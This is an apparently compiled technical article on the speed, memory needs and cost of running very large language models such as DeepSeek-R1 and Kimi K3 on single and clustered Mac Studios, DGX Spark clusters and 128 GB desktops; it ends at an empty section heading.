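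## DeepSeek-R1 on a single Mac Studio

In March 2025 Apple began selling a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory for about $10,000. It could hold DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released two months earlier. In a test that May it generated about 11 tokens a second, faster than most people read. It was slow with long prompts, taking a minute to process 11,000 tokens, and a large coding project can easily reach 100,000. Apple's next chip of this class, the M5 Ultra of September 2026, mainly speeds up prompt processing.

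### Why R1 fits on a Mac

In most desktop computers, the graphics processor has its own fast memory, separate from the larger, slower main memory. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, the top consumer graphics card of 2025, has 32 GB. R1 takes up about 377 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, so it would fill a dozen of those cards. Keeping most of the weights in main memory is cheaper, but then either the graphics processor fetches them over a slow connection or the main processor does the calculations.

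Apple's chips use unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and graphics processor share. The M3 Ultra reads from it at 819 GB/s, less than half the bandwidth of an RTX 5090 but several times that of an ordinary desktop's main memory. That bandwidth suits a mixture-of-experts model like R1. The previous Mac Studio had at most 192 GB of memory. Two other small computers popular for AI, NVIDIA's DGX Spark and machines with AMD's AI Max chip, have 128 GB. Geerling notes in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that R1 won't run on a single DGX Spark or AI Max machine.

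R1 fits on a single Mac Studio only in compressed form. DeepSeek released it at about 8 bits per weight, which takes up nearly 700 GB. A common 4-bit version called Q4_K_M, which keeps some parts at higher precision, needs about 405 GB, according to the website Hardware Corner. Unlike Kimi K3, R1 was not trained at 4 bits, so its 4-bit versions lose some accuracy.

### The May 2025 test

DeepSeek published an improved version, R1-0528, on 28 May 2025. Two days later a Mac Studio owner ran it with two free programs, Apple's machine-learning software MLX and llama.cpp, which volunteers maintain for many kinds of hardware. The results are in SomeOddCodeGuy's *Running Deepseek R1 0528 q4_K_M and mlx 4-bit on a Mac Studio*.

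| Software | Weights | Prompt | Reading speed | Time to read | Writing speed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLX | 4-bit | about 11,000 tokens | 189 tokens/s | 59 seconds | 11.2 tokens/s | about 4 minutes |
| llama.cpp | Q4_K_M | 11,090 tokens | 77 tokens/s | 144 seconds | 4.3 tokens/s | about 9 minutes |

MLX was about two and a half times as fast as llama.cpp in both stages. The gap in total time was slightly smaller because the MLX answer seems to have been longer. llama.cpp generated 1,662 tokens, while the MLX timings imply about 2,100.

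Memory use peaked at 422 GB with MLX, around 45 GB more than the weights alone should need. That left well over 100 GB for other programs or a longer conversation. The test measured how fast R1 runs on this machine, but SomeOddCodeGuy had not yet checked whether rounding the weights to 4 bits made the answers worse.

### Why it wrote so far below the ceiling

R1 has 37 billion active parameters. At 4.5 bits each, they take up 20.8 GB, which the Mac Studio must read from memory for every token. Its memory bandwidth of 819 GB/s therefore limits it to 39 tokens a second. MLX reached 28% of that speed, taking 90 milliseconds per token instead of 25, and llama.cpp reached 11%.

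Part of the loss occurs even in short conversations. oMLX's *Community Benchmarks* collects results from users of a program built on MLX. Some are for GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that has a similar design to R1 and about 40 billion active parameters. On the same Mac at 4 bits, GLM-5 wrote 16.6 tokens a second after a prompt of only about 1,000 tokens. Each token took 60 milliseconds, although reading the weights should take about 27. The likely cause is the short delays between the many small operations each token requires, which LMSYS also found when it ran K3 on data-center GPUs. R1 also uses eight small experts out of 256 in most layers, so the processor has to read from scattered places in memory instead of one long stretch.

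Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* found a similar pattern with smaller models. A Mac Studio with twice the bandwidth of two rival machines generated only 27% to 82% more tokens per second.

The rest of the loss grows with the length of the conversation. *M3 Ultra Mac Studio 512GB prompt and write speeds for Deepseek V3* (SomeOddCodeGuy, April 2025) reports speeds for DeepSeek V3, which has the same design as R1. With llama.cpp and Q4_K_M weights, V3's writing speed fell from 10.9 tokens a second at a context of 4,700 tokens to 6.7 at 12,700, an increase of 58 milliseconds per token.

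Reading the KV cache explains most of that. At the time, llama.cpp stored full keys and values for every attention head, which took 157 GB for a context of 32,000 tokens, or 4.8 MB per token. The extra 8,000 tokens took 38 GB, which the M3 Ultra takes 47 milliseconds to read. A 157 GB cache also wouldn't have fit in memory beside 405 GB of weights.

By the time of the R1 test, llama.cpp was storing the cache in the compressed form DeepSeek designed, similar to the one K3 uses in 24 of its layers. A context of 65,536 tokens took only 8.7 GB, and one twice as long took 17.4 GB. But llama.cpp generated text more slowly than it had in April, at 4.3 tokens a second. The compression is probably part of the reason, because it saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Each of R1's 128 attention heads processes the whole compressed list for every earlier token. At 11,000 tokens, that takes about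 190 billion operations for each new token, compared with 74 billion for the weights. SomeOddCodeGuy had used llama.cpp's faster method of computing attention in April, but turning it on with R1 made prompt reading extremely slow.

An owner can recover some of the unused bandwidth by running several requests at once. In one GLM-5 test, oMLX's *GLM-5-4bit_副本*, running eight requests at once raised the total speed from 17 to 44 tokens a second, but each request got only 5.5. That would suit a program that runs several agents in parallel better than one person waiting for an answer.

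### Waiting for a long prompt

According to Hardware Corner, computing speed is the main limit on how fast the software reads a prompt, which it does in blocks of, for example, 512 tokens. The M3 Ultra read 189 tokens a second, and each token took 74 billion operations on R1's weights, so it was doing about 14 trillion useful operations a second. Its graphics processor lacks the dedicated matrix-multiplication units that NVIDIA's have had for years.

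Willison describes a way around this in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*. EXO Labs used a DGX Spark to process the prompt and an M3 Ultra to generate the answer. On a small 8-billion-parameter model with a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the pair was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone.

Slow reading matters most in coding. A coding agent may need to read the project's files, its own earlier steps and the output of every test it has run, which can add up to 100,000 tokens. R1 would take 8.8 minutes to read that much at 189 tokens a second, and almost 22 minutes with llama.cpp at 77 tokens a second.

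These estimates are too low, because attention takes more work per token as the prompt gets longer. The GLM-5 results from oMLX show the effect on a 512 GB M3 Ultra at 4 bits:

| Prompt length | Reading speed | Wait for the first word | Writing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 186 tokens/s | 6 seconds | 16.6 tokens/s |
| 4,096 tokens | 180 tokens/s | 23 seconds | 13.8 tokens/s |
| 8,192 tokens | 154 tokens/s | 53 seconds | 13.1 tokens/s |
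| 16,384 tokens | 117 tokens/s | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 12.0 tokens/s |
| 32,768 tokens | 77 tokens/s | 7 minutes | 10.4 tokens/s |

Doubling GLM-5's prompt from 16,384 to 32,768 tokens tripled the wait. If the trend continues, it would need about 50 minutes for 100,000 tokens. R1 was faster than GLM-5 at 11,000 tokens, but if it slowed in the same proportion, its wait at 100,000 would be closer to 40 minutes than to nine. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of R1 at that length on this machine, so the R1 estimate is a rough guess.

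The Mac Studio rarely has to process the whole text at once. The KV cache covers the earlier text, so on later turns the machine processes only what is new, according to Hardware Corner. Real coding sessions suit this caching well. SemiAnalysis, which replays recorded sessions to test data-center chips, reports that the context grows with each turn and that most of each request comes from the cache.

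Suppose a session reaches 100,000 tokens in 50 turns, each adding 2,000. Without a cache, the machine would reread the whole session on every turn, processing 2.55 million tokens in total. At 189 tokens a second, that would take 3.7 hours. With a cache, it reads each token only once, which takes 8.8 minutes in total, or an average of about 11 seconds per turn. Later turns take longer than average. In the GLM-5 test, processing ran at 58 tokens a second during the second half of the longest prompt. At that speed, 2,000 tokens would take about 35 seconds.

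The cache helps only if the beginning of the text stays exactly the same. If an agent program updates the time in its instructions or shortens old messages to save space, the machine must reread everything after the change. Opening a large project for the first time also requires waiting for the machine to read all the text.

Software improvements have already shortened these waits on the same hardware. In an early Hardware Corner test using llama.cpp and Q4_K_M weights, DeepSeek V3 took 14.8 minutes to read 8,001 tokens, or 9 tokens a second. After an update in April 2025, SomeOddCodeGuy measured about 60 tokens a second.

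A machine that generates tokens quickly can still take longer overall if it processes the prompt slowly. Tom's Hardware compared a Mac Studio that had the smaller M4 Max chip with a machine using NVIDIA's GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark, at a context of 32,768 tokens. The NVIDIA machine generated fewer tokens per second but finished well ahead because it processed the prompt much faster.

### The M5 Ultra

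Apple (2026) announced the M5 Ultra in August 2026 and began deliveries on 22 September. It still supports up to 512 GB of memory, but memory bandwidth is 50% higher, at 1.2 TB/s. The larger change is that each of its up to 80 GPU cores now has a unit for multiplying matrices, which Apple calls a Neural Accelerator. Apple says the chip processes prompts up to four times as fast as the M3 Ultra in LM Studio, a program for running models. Apple's announcements are inconsistent about the increase in peak computing speed for AI, giving it as 4.3 times in one place and 4.5 times in another.

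Generating text shouldn't speed up nearly as much, since it depends on memory bandwidth. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS*, published on the day of the announcement, overlooked this when it predicted more than 120 tokens a second on the M5 Ultra with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller and newer DeepSeek model. The prediction multiplied the 35 tokens a second that MacStories got on an M3 Ultra by four, but the increase in bandwidth alone would give about 52.

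The first independent measurements are in line with the lower estimate. *Mac Studio M5 Ultra vs M3 Ultra* (Lawton, 2026) compares two machines with 256 GB each on a Python debugging task. With Qwen 3.8 27B, a dense model in a 36 GB file (about 11 bits per weight), the M5 Ultra generated text 42% faster, slightly less than the gain in bandwidth. With Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model of 125 billion parameters in 109 GB (about 7 bits per weight), it was 66% faster and reached 114 tokens a second. Lawton concludes that memory can't account for the whole improvement. The new graphics processor may also perform the small operations between memory reads faster, which would help a mixture-of-experts model most.

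Other reviewers also tested the 256 GB version. Viticci (2026), in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, used Flash-Next to run personal assistants and compared the machine with a 512 GB M3 Ultra. On the M5 Ultra, the assistants began to answer sooner and stayed fast as sessions grew, as faster prompt processing should allow. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* tested a $12,299 machine and praised it for running AI models, but criticized the price of extra memory. Dent (2026), in *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*, concluded that the M5 Ultra is worth the extra money over the smaller M5 Max for only a few buyers.

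Detailed prompt-processing speeds are available for the M5 Max, which has the same matrix units but half the graphics cores and bandwidth. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) reports that a laptop with that chip, running Qwen3.5-122B, processed prompts at 881 to 1,239 tokens a second and generated text at 55 to 66, depending on context length. At a context of 32,000 tokens, it still processed 1,068 tokens a second. The model took up 72 to 76 GB, so its weights were probably stored at 4 to 5 bits each. NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card, processed prompts 2.4 times as fast and generated text 1.7 times as fast.

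Qwen3.5-122B uses about 10 billion parameters per token, so reading 1,068 tokens a second takes about 21 trillion operations a second. With twice as many cores and the same efficiency, an M5 Ultra would read prompts with R1 at nearly 600 tokens a second, three times as fast as the M3 Ultra. By this rough estimate, Apple's "up to four times" looks a little optimistic for a model like R1.

Only the 512 GB version can hold R1 at 4 bits. It went on sale on 28 October 2026 for $22,299, more than twice its predecessor's price, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299* (2026). No reviewer appears to have published a test of it by early December. If R1 speeds up as much as Lawton's two models did, it would generate 16 to 19 tokens a second. The 11,000-token prompt from the 2025 test would take 15 to 20 seconds to process instead of 59, and processing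 100,000 tokens for the first time could still take about ten minutes or more.

Buyers are more likely to run newer models of a similar size. Pinggy's *Self-Hosting LLMs on the 512GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026) lists a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion parameters, at 418 GB, leaving room for a long conversation. MacStories reports that a single M3 Ultra with 512 GB ran GLM-5.2 at up to 17 tokens a second and Kimi K3 at up to 3. K3's released files are almost three times the size of that machine's memory, so it must have either used a much smaller copy or read weights from the internal drive.

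## Kimi K3 on four linked Mac Studios

In 2026 Alex Ziskind, who tests hardware for running AI models locally, ran a compressed copy of Kimi K3 on four linked Mac Studios. Each had 512 GB of memory and had cost about $16,000, or roughly $64,000 for all four. In a summary of the demonstration, MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI applications, reported that the machines read prompts at 238 tokens a second and wrote at 14.7. The summary doesn't give the length of the prompt.

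In August 2026, a hobbyist also ran the full 1.56 TB release of K3 at home on sixteen small NVIDIA computers. Linked machines can combine their memory fairly easily, but it is harder to combine their speed because they have to exchange results many times for every token.

### What the four Macs ran

The original K3 model takes up 1.56 TB and averages about 4.5 bits per weight, although MindStudio calls it an 8-bit model. Ziskind's copy kept all 896 experts per layer and took up 817 GB, or 2.35 bits per weight. Unsloth's measurements suggest that at about that size, K3's top-ranked token differs from the original's 10% to 16% of the time.

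MindStudio doesn't name the copy, but it was probably the one kernelpool describes in *Kimi-K3-2bit-UVMAX*, because that copy's parts add up to 817 GB. That copy stores the routed experts at 2 bits plus scales, attention at 6 bits and the shared experts at 8 bits.

MindStudio also says that two Macs wouldn't have left enough room for a long conversation, but this seems wrong. Two of these machines have about 1,100 GB of memory, and K3's cache takes only 29 GB even at its full million tokens. In *Kimi-K3-Alis-MLX-Dynamic-2.71bpw*, avlp12 ran a larger, 948 GB copy of K3 on two 512 GB Mac Studios, generating 5.7 tokens a second after a very short prompt. The other two Macs in Ziskind's cluster were useful mainly for speed.

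### Two ways to divide a model

Suppose the owner gives each of four Macs about 23 of K3's 93 layers. For each token, the first Mac works through its layers and passes the result to the second, and so on. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism. With one user, three Macs are always waiting, because the model can't start on the next token until it has finished the current one. The cluster has four times the memory of one Mac but writes no faster than a single Mac would if it could hold the whole model:

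time per token = bytes read ÷ bandwidth of one machine + handoffs × delay

The alternative is to divide every layer, which engineers call tensor parallelism. K3 has 96 attention heads, so each Mac takes 24. The matrices inside each expert are 3,072 numbers wide, so each Mac takes a strip of 768. All four Macs then read their share of the weights at the same time. But each ends up with only part of a sum, and it needs the other three parts before it can go on. The machines usually have to exchange these twice per layer, once after attention and once after the experts, which makes about 186 exchanges per token in K3:

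time per token = bytes read ÷ combined bandwidth + exchanges × delay

avlp12 used a variation for the two-Mac run. Each Mac held half of the experts and its own full copy of everything else. This needs only one exchange in each of the 92 layers with experts, but both Macs have to read all the always-used weights for every token. By the sizes avlp12 gives, each Mac read about 39 GB per token, compared with 48 GB for a single machine doing everything. The second Mac therefore doubled the memory but could cut the reading time by only about a sixth.

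### Why delay matters more than the cable's capacity

In avlp12's run, each exchange during decode carried only 7 KB. Geerling puts the real capacity of a Thunderbolt 5 connection between Macs at 50 to 60 gigabits a second, which can carry 7 KB in about a microsecond. But until late 2025, data took about 300 microseconds to get from one Mac's memory to another's, so doubling the cable's capacity would have saved only half a microsecond of that.

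Much of the delay came from sending data through the operating system's ordinary network software. Apple's technical note *TN3205* describes how to bypass that software with remote direct memory access (RDMA). The receiving program sets aside an area of memory in advance, and the Thunderbolt controller copies incoming data straight into it. Apple added RDMA in macOS 26.2 for Macs with Thunderbolt 5, and the owner has to turn it on from the recovery menu.

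Geerling reports that RDMA cut the delay per exchange from 300 microseconds to under 50. With 186 exchanges per token, that reduces the total delay from 56 milliseconds per token to about 9. Ziskind's cluster took 68 milliseconds per token with RDMA, so by this estimate it would have generated fewer than nine tokens a second without RDMA.

The delay can be much shorter than 50 microseconds. Hellas' *Bonus Round I* reports round trips between a MacBook and a Linux computer of about 10 microseconds for small messages and about 60 microseconds for 16 KB messages. But the Mac sometimes responded tens of milliseconds late, apparently because its receiver had gone into a low-power state. With 186 exchanges per token, even a rare pause of that length would be noticeable.

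Delay matters less in prefill because each exchange between the Macs covers a whole block of prompt tokens. At 238 tokens a second and 208 billion operations per token, Ziskind's cluster did about 50 trillion useful operations a second, or 12 trillion per Mac. The single Mac that ran DeepSeek-R1 did 14 trillion. Four Macs therefore read prompts almost four times as fast as one could, but a 100,000-token project would still take at least seven minutes to read the first time.

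### Why the cluster wrote 14.7 tokens a second

The four Macs can together read 3.3 TB a second from memory. K3's 104 billion active weights take up 31 GB at an average of 2.35 bits each, so reading them once per token limits the cluster to 107 tokens a second. It reached 14% of that.

This ceiling is too high because the average again understates the size of the parts that every token uses. In kernelpool's copy, generating each token requires reading about 14 GB of expert weights and 49 GB of parts stored at higher precision. The total of 63 GB lowers the ceiling to 52 tokens a second. The measured speed of 14.7 tokens a second is 28% of that ceiling, about the same share as R1 reached on one Mac.

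If Ziskind used that copy, the result also confirms that the Macs were working in parallel. Splitting K3 by layers would have limited the cluster to 13 tokens a second, because only one Mac would have been reading at a time.

Reading the weights takes 19 of the 68 milliseconds per token, and exchanges between the Macs take perhaps 9. The most likely explanation for the remaining 40 or so is the delay around the many small operations inside each machine. GLM-5 lost about 33 milliseconds per token on a single Mac, with no exchanges. Dividing a layer among four Macs makes each operation smaller, but every Mac still has to start all of them.

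avlp12's measurements support this. The 92 exchanges took about 8 milliseconds per token, 5% of the total, and avlp12 concluded that the bottleneck was computing inside each Mac. A faster cable would have done little for that setup.

### Four hours for one web application

Ziskind also had the cluster build a web application from a single detailed prompt, using a coding agent called OpenCode. MindStudio's *Kimi K3 on 4 Mac Studios vs Abacus AI Supercomputer* describes the application as a trading dashboard with made-up data, a dark mode and basic tests. The cluster took about four hours, while a cloud service from Abacus AI took about 15 minutes. Both results worked.

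The cloud service ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 with a different agent program, so the sixteenfold gap doesn't measure the hardware alone. Abacus also offers K3, which would have been a fairer comparison. At 14.7 tokens a second, the cluster could have written at most about 212,000 tokens in four hours. K3 reasons at length before each step, so it may have written far more tokens than the other models for the same job.

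MindStudio attributes most of the wait to prefill, which is plausible only if the software reread much of the conversation at each step. With a working cache, it would read only the new text, and even 200,000 new tokens would take about 14 minutes at 238 tokens a second.

MindStudio's second article puts the cost of the four Macs in six figures, but at $16,000 each they would total $64,000. Apple no longer sells that model. Four M5 Ultra machines with 512 GB would cost about $89,000 at the October 2026 price. They should run such a job faster, but no one seems to have published a K3 run on them.

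### Trillion-parameter models on two and four Macs

Geerling had tested a similar cluster in December 2025. Apple lent the four Mac Studios, two with 512 GB and two with 256 GB, which would have cost just under $40,000. The largest model was Kimi K2 Thinking, with a trillion parameters in about 600 GB. Geerling ran it with Exo, EXO Labs' program for linking computers, which divides each layer and uses RDMA. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* gives the results in figures, though Geerling's post has no prompt lengths:

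| Macs | DeepSeek V3.1 | Time per token | Kimi K2 Thinking | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1 tokens/s | 47 ms | too large | – |
| 2 | 27.8 tokens/s | 36 ms | 21.6 tokens/s | 46 ms |
| 4 | 32.5 tokens/s | 31 ms | 28.3 tokens/s | 35 ms |

Four Macs ran DeepSeek V3.1 only about one and a half times as fast as one. The three measurements fit a time per token of about 22 milliseconds divided by the number of Macs, plus a fixed 25 milliseconds. The 22 milliseconds is close to the time one Mac needs to read the active weights at about 4 bits per weight. If this pattern held for larger clusters, no number of these Macs would exceed 40 tokens a second.

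Geerling also tried llama.cpp, which assigns each machine different layers of the model. It generated 18.5 tokens a second with K2 Thinking on two Macs, close to Exo's 21.6. With the smaller Qwen3 235B, llama.cpp slowed with each added machine, while Exo reached 32 tokens a second on all four.

Geerling says the Macs run under 250 watts, apparently meaning each one, and gives no total for the four. BriefRead's *Apple did what Nvidia wouldn't* (2025), a summary of someone else's video, reports that a Mac Studio cluster draws about 480 watts with a mixture-of-experts model and 600 with a dense one, both less than a microwave oven uses.

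A later run on two Macs used Kimi K2.7 Code, another trillion-parameter model, in its released form, with 4-bit experts and everything else at 16 bits. In a guide posted on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.7-Code*, an owner of two 512 GB Mac Studios reports generating about 20 tokens a second. The machines processed a 7,016-token prompt in 24.5 seconds, or 286 tokens a second.

The second Mac made it possible to keep the original weights, but the pair was no faster than one Mac running a compressed copy. oMLX reports 21.2 tokens a second for the closely related Kimi K2.6, compressed to 3.3 bits on one M3 Ultra, after a prompt of about 1,000 tokens. A second machine would add very little for someone who can accept that loss of precision.

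Readers of the guide disagreed about whether the pair was usable. One objected that a coding agent's input quickly reaches 60,000 to 80,000 tokens, causing a wait of about four minutes. Another thought that wait was reasonable for one of the best models in the world and blamed the long prompts on careless setup. The guide's settings add to the waiting by turning off the stored cache, so the machines reread the whole conversation on every turn. In the earlier example of a session that grows to 100,000 tokens over 50 turns, rereading would take about two and a half hours in total.

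These clusters also crash more than single machines. Getting the pair working for the K2.7 guide took many hours and several reboots. A network setting returned to its default after every restart, and the model then answered a request or two normally before producing gibberish. If a Mac ran out of memory, only restarting it would free the memory. Geerling, who was using prerelease software, also had to restart the whole cluster repeatedly.

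### How many machines can share a model

MindStudio says that K3 can run on one, two, four or eight Macs but not three, because its dimensions have to divide evenly. Even division is a real constraint in general. A model with eight sets of attention keys and values, for example, can't split them equally among three machines. But K3's 96 heads and 3,072-wide experts both divide by three. Its vocabulary of 163,840 tokens does not, although software can pad the output layer or give each machine a full copy. If three Macs don't work, the limit is probably in the current software.

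The same argument came up on NVIDIA's user forum. In *Running Kimi K3 on 24 DGX Spark Systems*, Summer_DGX_24 (2026) planned to split K3 across 24 machines and pointed out that the number of machines doesn't strictly have to be a power of two. But 24 is awkward because each machine would get a strip of only 128 numbers from each expert, which the software appeared to pad to 256, possibly wasting a lot of memory. Each machine would also get four attention heads, too few for the fastest version of the attention code.

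A better layout for 24 machines combines the two ways of splitting. Three groups of eight would each hold 31 layers, and the machines in each group would split each layer between them. Every exchange would involve eight machines instead of 24. Summer_DGX_24 hadn't posted a result by late August 2026, when aisling42 asked whether the plan was still going ahead.

RDMA over Thunderbolt works only between directly connected Macs, so four Macs need six cables to connect each one to every other. Geerling found no Thunderbolt 5 switch that could replace the cables, and eight fully connected Macs would need seven ports each. For larger clusters, Apple suggests a ring, in which each Mac passes data to the next. A ring needs fewer ports but adds delay to every exchange.

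### Sixteen DGX Sparks

Sixteen DGX Sparks with 128 GB each have about 2 TB of memory, enough for K3's released weights. A commenter on Moonshot AI's page for K3 proposed such a cluster as the cheapest reasonable way to run the model, at about $100,000. In August 2026, ciprianveg reported building one at home by combining eight machines with a brother's eight (*Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*). Another forum member put its power use at just over 2,000 watts, which requires two ordinary circuits in an American house.

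The first speed test, which showed more than 21 tokens a second, was misleading. The cluster used speculative decoding, and the model was repeating itself, which made its next tokens easy for the draft model to guess. After fixing this, ciprianveg got about 15 tokens a second in real use with little context and under 9 with 64,000 tokens of context, and judged the cluster too slow for a coding agent.

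Later that month a newer draft model and other software changes helped a good deal. ciprianveg then measured these speeds, each with a new prompt of 2,048 tokens on top of the earlier text:

| Earlier text | Reading speed | Writing speed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 611 tokens/s | 21.1 tokens/s |
| 60,000 tokens | 684 tokens/s | 13.0 tokens/s |
| 120,000 tokens | 650 tokens/s | 11.3 tokens/s |

At 120,000 tokens, the first word took 170 seconds to appear. K3 passed 60 of 69 tasks in a tool-use test, and ciprianveg now described the cluster as starting to be usable for coding.

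The Sparks cost perhaps 50% more than Ziskind's Macs, but they run K3 at its released precision and process prompts more than two and a half times as fast. The link between them may still be limiting their speed. Each had a 100-gigabit connection, which ciprianveg planned to double.

Smaller models can run on smaller clusters. *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster*, a post on the same forum, describes four machines with the DGX Spark's chip running GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, with 15% of its experts removed to leave 636 billion parameters. With 32,000 tokens of context, the cluster generated about 21 tokens a second and read prompts at 476 tokens a second. The single Mac that ran GLM-5 had slowed to generating 10 and reading 77 at about that length. Four Sparks would cost about $25,000, a quarter of the price of the sixteen Sparks and slightly more than one M5 Ultra Mac Studio with 512 GB.

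### Linking machines over the internet

No one appears to have published a run of a model as large as K3 on home computers linked over the ordinary internet. The fastest method wouldn't work because of network delays. If data takes 20 milliseconds to get from one home to another, K3's 186 exchanges per token would take at least 3.7 seconds.

Splitting the model by layers is more realistic. Four people in different homes, each with a 512 GB Mac Studio, could each hold a quarter of K3's layers. Each token would then need only four trips between homes, including the one back to the start, for a total of 80 milliseconds. Reading the weights would add 77 milliseconds and the small operations about 40, giving around five tokens a second, close to what avlp12 got from two Macs on one desk. With sixteen homes, the trips alone would take 320 milliseconds, and the group would generate fewer than three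 tokens a second. Restarting any one of the computers would also stop the answer for everyone.

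## Models of 100 to 400 billion parameters on 128 GB desktops and edge boards

In late November 2026, a small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory cost between $3,500 and $8,000, compared with $22,299 for a Mac Studio with 512 GB. The 128 GB desktop runs models of about 120 billion parameters at 20 to 40 tokens a second. A 235-billion-parameter model fits only if its weights are compressed to about 4 bits each or less. A 397-billion-parameter model needs much heavier compression or has to keep some of its weights on the drive.

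### The machines and their prices

NVIDIA's DGX Spark combines the GB10 chip with 128 GB of unified memory. Dell, ASUS and others sell nearly identical boxes, which run NVIDIA's version of Linux. A newer relative for Windows, RTX Spark, appeared in laptops in October 2026. *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026) announced the first desktops on 18 November. AMD's competing chip is the Ryzen AI Max+ 395, also known as Strix Halo. Many small manufacturers use it, and AMD sells its own version as the Ryzen AI Halo.

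The prices below come from the makers' US stores, as collected in Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) and *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026).

| Machine | Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMKtec EVO-X2 | Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | $3,499.99 |
| ASUS Ascent GX10 | GB10 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $5,999 (sold out) |
| Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | RTX Spark | 128 GB | – | $5,999.99 |
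| Dell Pro Precision with GB10 | GB10 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $7,901 |
| GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro | Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 | 192 GB | 273 GB/s | $6,799 |

NVIDIA also sells a similar computer for robots, the Jetson AGX Thor developer kit. It has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 273 GB/s, and draws 40 to 130 watts depending on its power setting. By the bandwidth formula, it can generate text no faster than a DGX Spark. It cost $3,499 at its launch in August 2025, before memory became scarce.

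That shortage has pushed prices up quickly. NVIDIA raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 and attributed the increase to memory supply (*2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*, 2026). Dell's GB10 box with 128 GB and a 2 TB drive cost $4,139 in January and nearly twice that in November. In October, NVIDIA introduced a DGX Spark with only 64 GB that starts at $4,999 (Kampman, *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, 2026), more than the 128 GB version cost in the spring.

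The main successor so far adds memory but little speed. In May, AMD (2026) announced the Ryzen AI Max PRO 400 series, which supports up to 192 GB of memory, and GMKtec's EVO-X5 Pro is one of the first computers to use it. Memory capacity is 50% higher than on the older chip, but bandwidth is only about 7% higher. Voltgrid News reports that ServeTheHome tested the new machine with two small models and found that one fast computer with the older chip closely matched it.

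All these machines can run from an ordinary wall socket. ServeTheHome measured a peak of 198 watts for the EVO-X5 Pro and found that language models kept it below half load. The Ascent GX10 comes with a 240-watt adapter, according to StorageReview's *ASUS Ascent GX10 Review*.

### What fits in 128 GB

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, takes up 118 GB at exactly 4 bits per weight. Whether it fits depends on how much of the memory the graphics processor can use. On a 128 GB Ryzen machine, the startup settings allow 96 GB, and a change in Linux raises this to 120 GB, according to AMD's guide to linking four such machines, *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally*.

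These limits are probably in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than the decimal gigabytes normally used for model files, so in decimal units they would be 103 and 129 GB. Under Linux, a 118 GB model would then leave about 11 GB for the KV cache and working space, enough for a conversation of moderate length. But most "4-bit" copies average about 4.5 bits per weight, and at that precision Qwen3-235B takes up 132 GB and doesn't fit.

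Tech Times' *Local AI Inference Mini PC Now Runs 235B Models* (2026) reports that the EVO-X2 runs Qwen3-235B at about 11 tokens a second. It doesn't give the precision or prompt length, but it says the graphics processor can use 96 GB, and the model can have at most 3.5 bits per weight to fit in that space. The article also says that DeepSeek V3 fits comfortably in the same machine, which can't be right at any ordinary precision. V3 has 671 billion parameters, so it would have to average about 1.5 bits per weight, less than Unsloth's smallest copy of Kimi K3.

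Models half that size fit easily at 4 bits. AMD lists Qwen3.5-122B at 76 GB, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b takes up 65 GB. But at 8 bits, a 122-billion-parameter model is too large for one GB10 box, according to HotHardware's *Dell Pro Max GB10 Review*.

The 192 GB machines let the graphics processor use 160 GB, or about 172 GB in decimal units. Qwen3-235B fits at 4.5 bits per parameter with 40 GB to spare. AMD says the machines can run models of more than 300 billion parameters at 4 bits. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, with 310 billion parameters, would be slightly too large at 4.5 bits but would fit at 4.

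### The 397-billion-parameter demonstration

In June 2026 the Chinese memory company Longsys showed a 397-billion-parameter model running on a Ryzen AI Max+ 395 with 128 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a model that size takes up 199 GB. Longsys' *AIDIMM AILPBGA Make Global Debut* (2026) explains that the company's software moves experts out of memory, caches others and tries to fetch experts before the model needs them, so the demonstration used storage as well as memory. Longsys doesn't give the precision, which may also have been below 4 bits. To fit entirely in memory, the model would have had to average less than 2.6 bits per parameter.

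Longsys did not publish a speed either. TechRadar's *This tiny AMD PC just ran a massive 397B AI Model* points this out and infers that the model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion parameters per token. Longsys says 80- and 122-billion-parameter models run smoothly with 64 GB, but says only that the 397-billion-parameter one "was deployed locally".

A rough estimate is five tokens a second. At 4 bits, 17 billion active parameters take up 8.5 GB. Suppose half of those parameters are in routed experts and memory holds about half the model. If every expert is equally likely to be chosen, the machine must fetch about 2 GB per token from the drive. The fastest drive Longsys listed at the show reads 11 GB/s, so this takes nearly 0.2 seconds. Keeping the most often used experts in memory would raise the speed, but reading many small pieces would slow the drive down.

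TechRadar also credits compression inside the drive. Longsys (2026) gives a lossless compression ratio of up to 2:1 for its newer drives, but that figure is for a mix of files that includes office documents. Weights already rounded to 4 bits can't be compressed much further.

### Speeds for one user

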